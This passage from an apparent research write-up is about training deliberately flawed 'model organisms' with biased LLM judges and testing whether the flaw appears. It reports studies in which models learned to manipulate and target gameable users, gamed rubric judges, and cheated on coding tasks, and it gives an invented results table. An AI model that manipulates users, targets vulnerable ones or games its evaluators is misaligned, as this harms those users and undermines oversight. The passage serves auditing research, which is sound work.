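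On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, the trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests than it did before training. It still refused most unsafe ones, and more of those refusals were constructive. GPT-4.1 also preferred the trained model's general answers to those of the original model and of a model trained on the Skywork reward model's scores.

This shows that a principle written in plain language can influence a policy model through a judge's scores, even when the principle combines several goals. It is weaker evidence about biasing instructions, because the judge had been trained to follow principles and this one described behaviour that most judges already favour. *RewardAnything* also doesn't compare the result with training under a neutral principle and the same judge, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's general preferences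 rather than the principle's wording.

The flattery-prone rubrics that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested are closer to a harmful bias. Their effect was about three percentage points, so a biased prompt may not produce an obvious flaw.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models in conversations with simulated users, using the users' feedback as the reward. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning that they approved of harmful behaviour such as excessive validation. The models learned to manipulate them. Even when a very small fraction of the users were gameable, training could produce a model that targeted those users specifically.

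A simulated user is much like a judge with a persona. The result also matches the example of opinion and factual questions, except that here the model's behaviour depends on who is asking. An auditor who tested such a model only with ordinary users might find nothing wrong. The researchers claim only that their simulated feedback is plausible for a minority of real users, not that it is typical.

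### Testing the trained model for the flaw

Researchers can't conclude from the judge's prompt or its average bias that the trained model has the intended flaw. One reason is that the policy model's answers change during training. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of each flattering answer, and 2% of the policy model's answers are flattering at the start. The bias raises the average score by 0.01. If 90% of the answers are flattering by the end, it raises the average by 0.45, although the judge hasn't changed. Researchers who measured the average bias on a fixed set of answers before training would not have predicted either figure.

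The judge's other weaknesses also affect the policy model, even if nobody has biased the judge on purpose. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini scored Qwen2.5-7B's answers against ordinary rubrics during training. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini's common errors included giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

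A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the medical figure to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But judges without the rubric still preferred the original model to one trained with a stronger judge, while judges using the rubric preferred the trained model. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. An auditor who reported such faults in a model organism would be right, even though the biasing instruction never mentions them.

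Training length matters for the same reason. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, a stronger judge's score for its answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Models saved at steps 240 and 600 would therefore be different test cases, even with the same judge and prompt.

A behaviour that a judge rewards in one setting may also not appear in another. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models in conversation for following their written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations, while training them on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On new coding tasks, these models cheated as much as models trained on the coding tasks alone. Similarly, a judge that rewards agreement in short chats may not produce a model that agrees with a flawed plan halfway through a long project.

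A direct test needs at least three models: the original, a copy trained on the judge's verdicts under its neutral prompt, and a copy trained on its verdicts under the biasing instruction. Both copies should train on the same questions for the same number of steps. The biased judge should not score the test, because it could repeat its own mistakes. For factual claims, researchers can use questions with known answers. For opinions, they can ask the same question with and without the user's view and check whether the model's answer changes. The table shows invented results.

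| Model | Adopts the user's opinion | Endorses the user's false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 10% |
| Trained with the neutral prompt | 27% | 12% |
| Trained with the biasing instruction | 68% | 14% |

Training on this judge makes the model slightly more agreeable even under the neutral prompt, so the biasing instruction accounts for only 41 points of the 48-point increase on opinions. On false claims, it accounts for two points at most, which could easily be chance. The flaw in this model is agreement about opinions, even though the instruction "Prefer answers that agree with the user" mentioned no exceptions.

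Researchers should train each copy several times with different random seeds. If the results split as they did for Harris and colleagues, a researcher who trained only one model would have a one-in-three chance of getting one that hadn't learned to follow the description. The audit should then use the specific models whose behaviour the researchers have measured, since another model trained the same way may not have the flaw.
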